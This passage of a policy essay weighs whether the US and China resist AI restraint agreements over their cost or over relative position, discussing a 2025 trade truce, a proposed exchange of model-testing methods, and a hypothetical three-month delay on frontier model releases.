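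However, these understandings don't require either side to spend much, stop anything or admit an inspector, and outsiders couldn't easily tell if one side violated them. Governments sign agreements that require so little whether or not they worry about relative position, so these agreements alone can't show which explanation is right.

The trade truce of late 2025 is evidence that agreements can succeed without being neutral. The two governments suspended export rules that affected their relative strength, and the deal went through because each side got something in return.

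Bessent's exchange of testing methods, if it happens, could favour China slightly more than the rest. American companies saw dangerous behaviour first and probably know more about testing for it, so China would learn more than it taught. That would be a very small version of the sharing Stafford and Trager describe, in which the laggard receives knowledge the leader has already tried out. China hasn't promised any restraint in return.

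A costlier agreement would show whether the two governments resist restraint because of its cost or because of its effect on their relative position. Both could, for example, make their companies wait three months before releasing any new frontier model, which would lose both sides money but leave the gap between them roughly unchanged. If they agreed to that but still refused to bargain over chips, relative position would be the likelier obstacle. If they refused the delay as well, the cost of restraint itself would be a large part of the problem.
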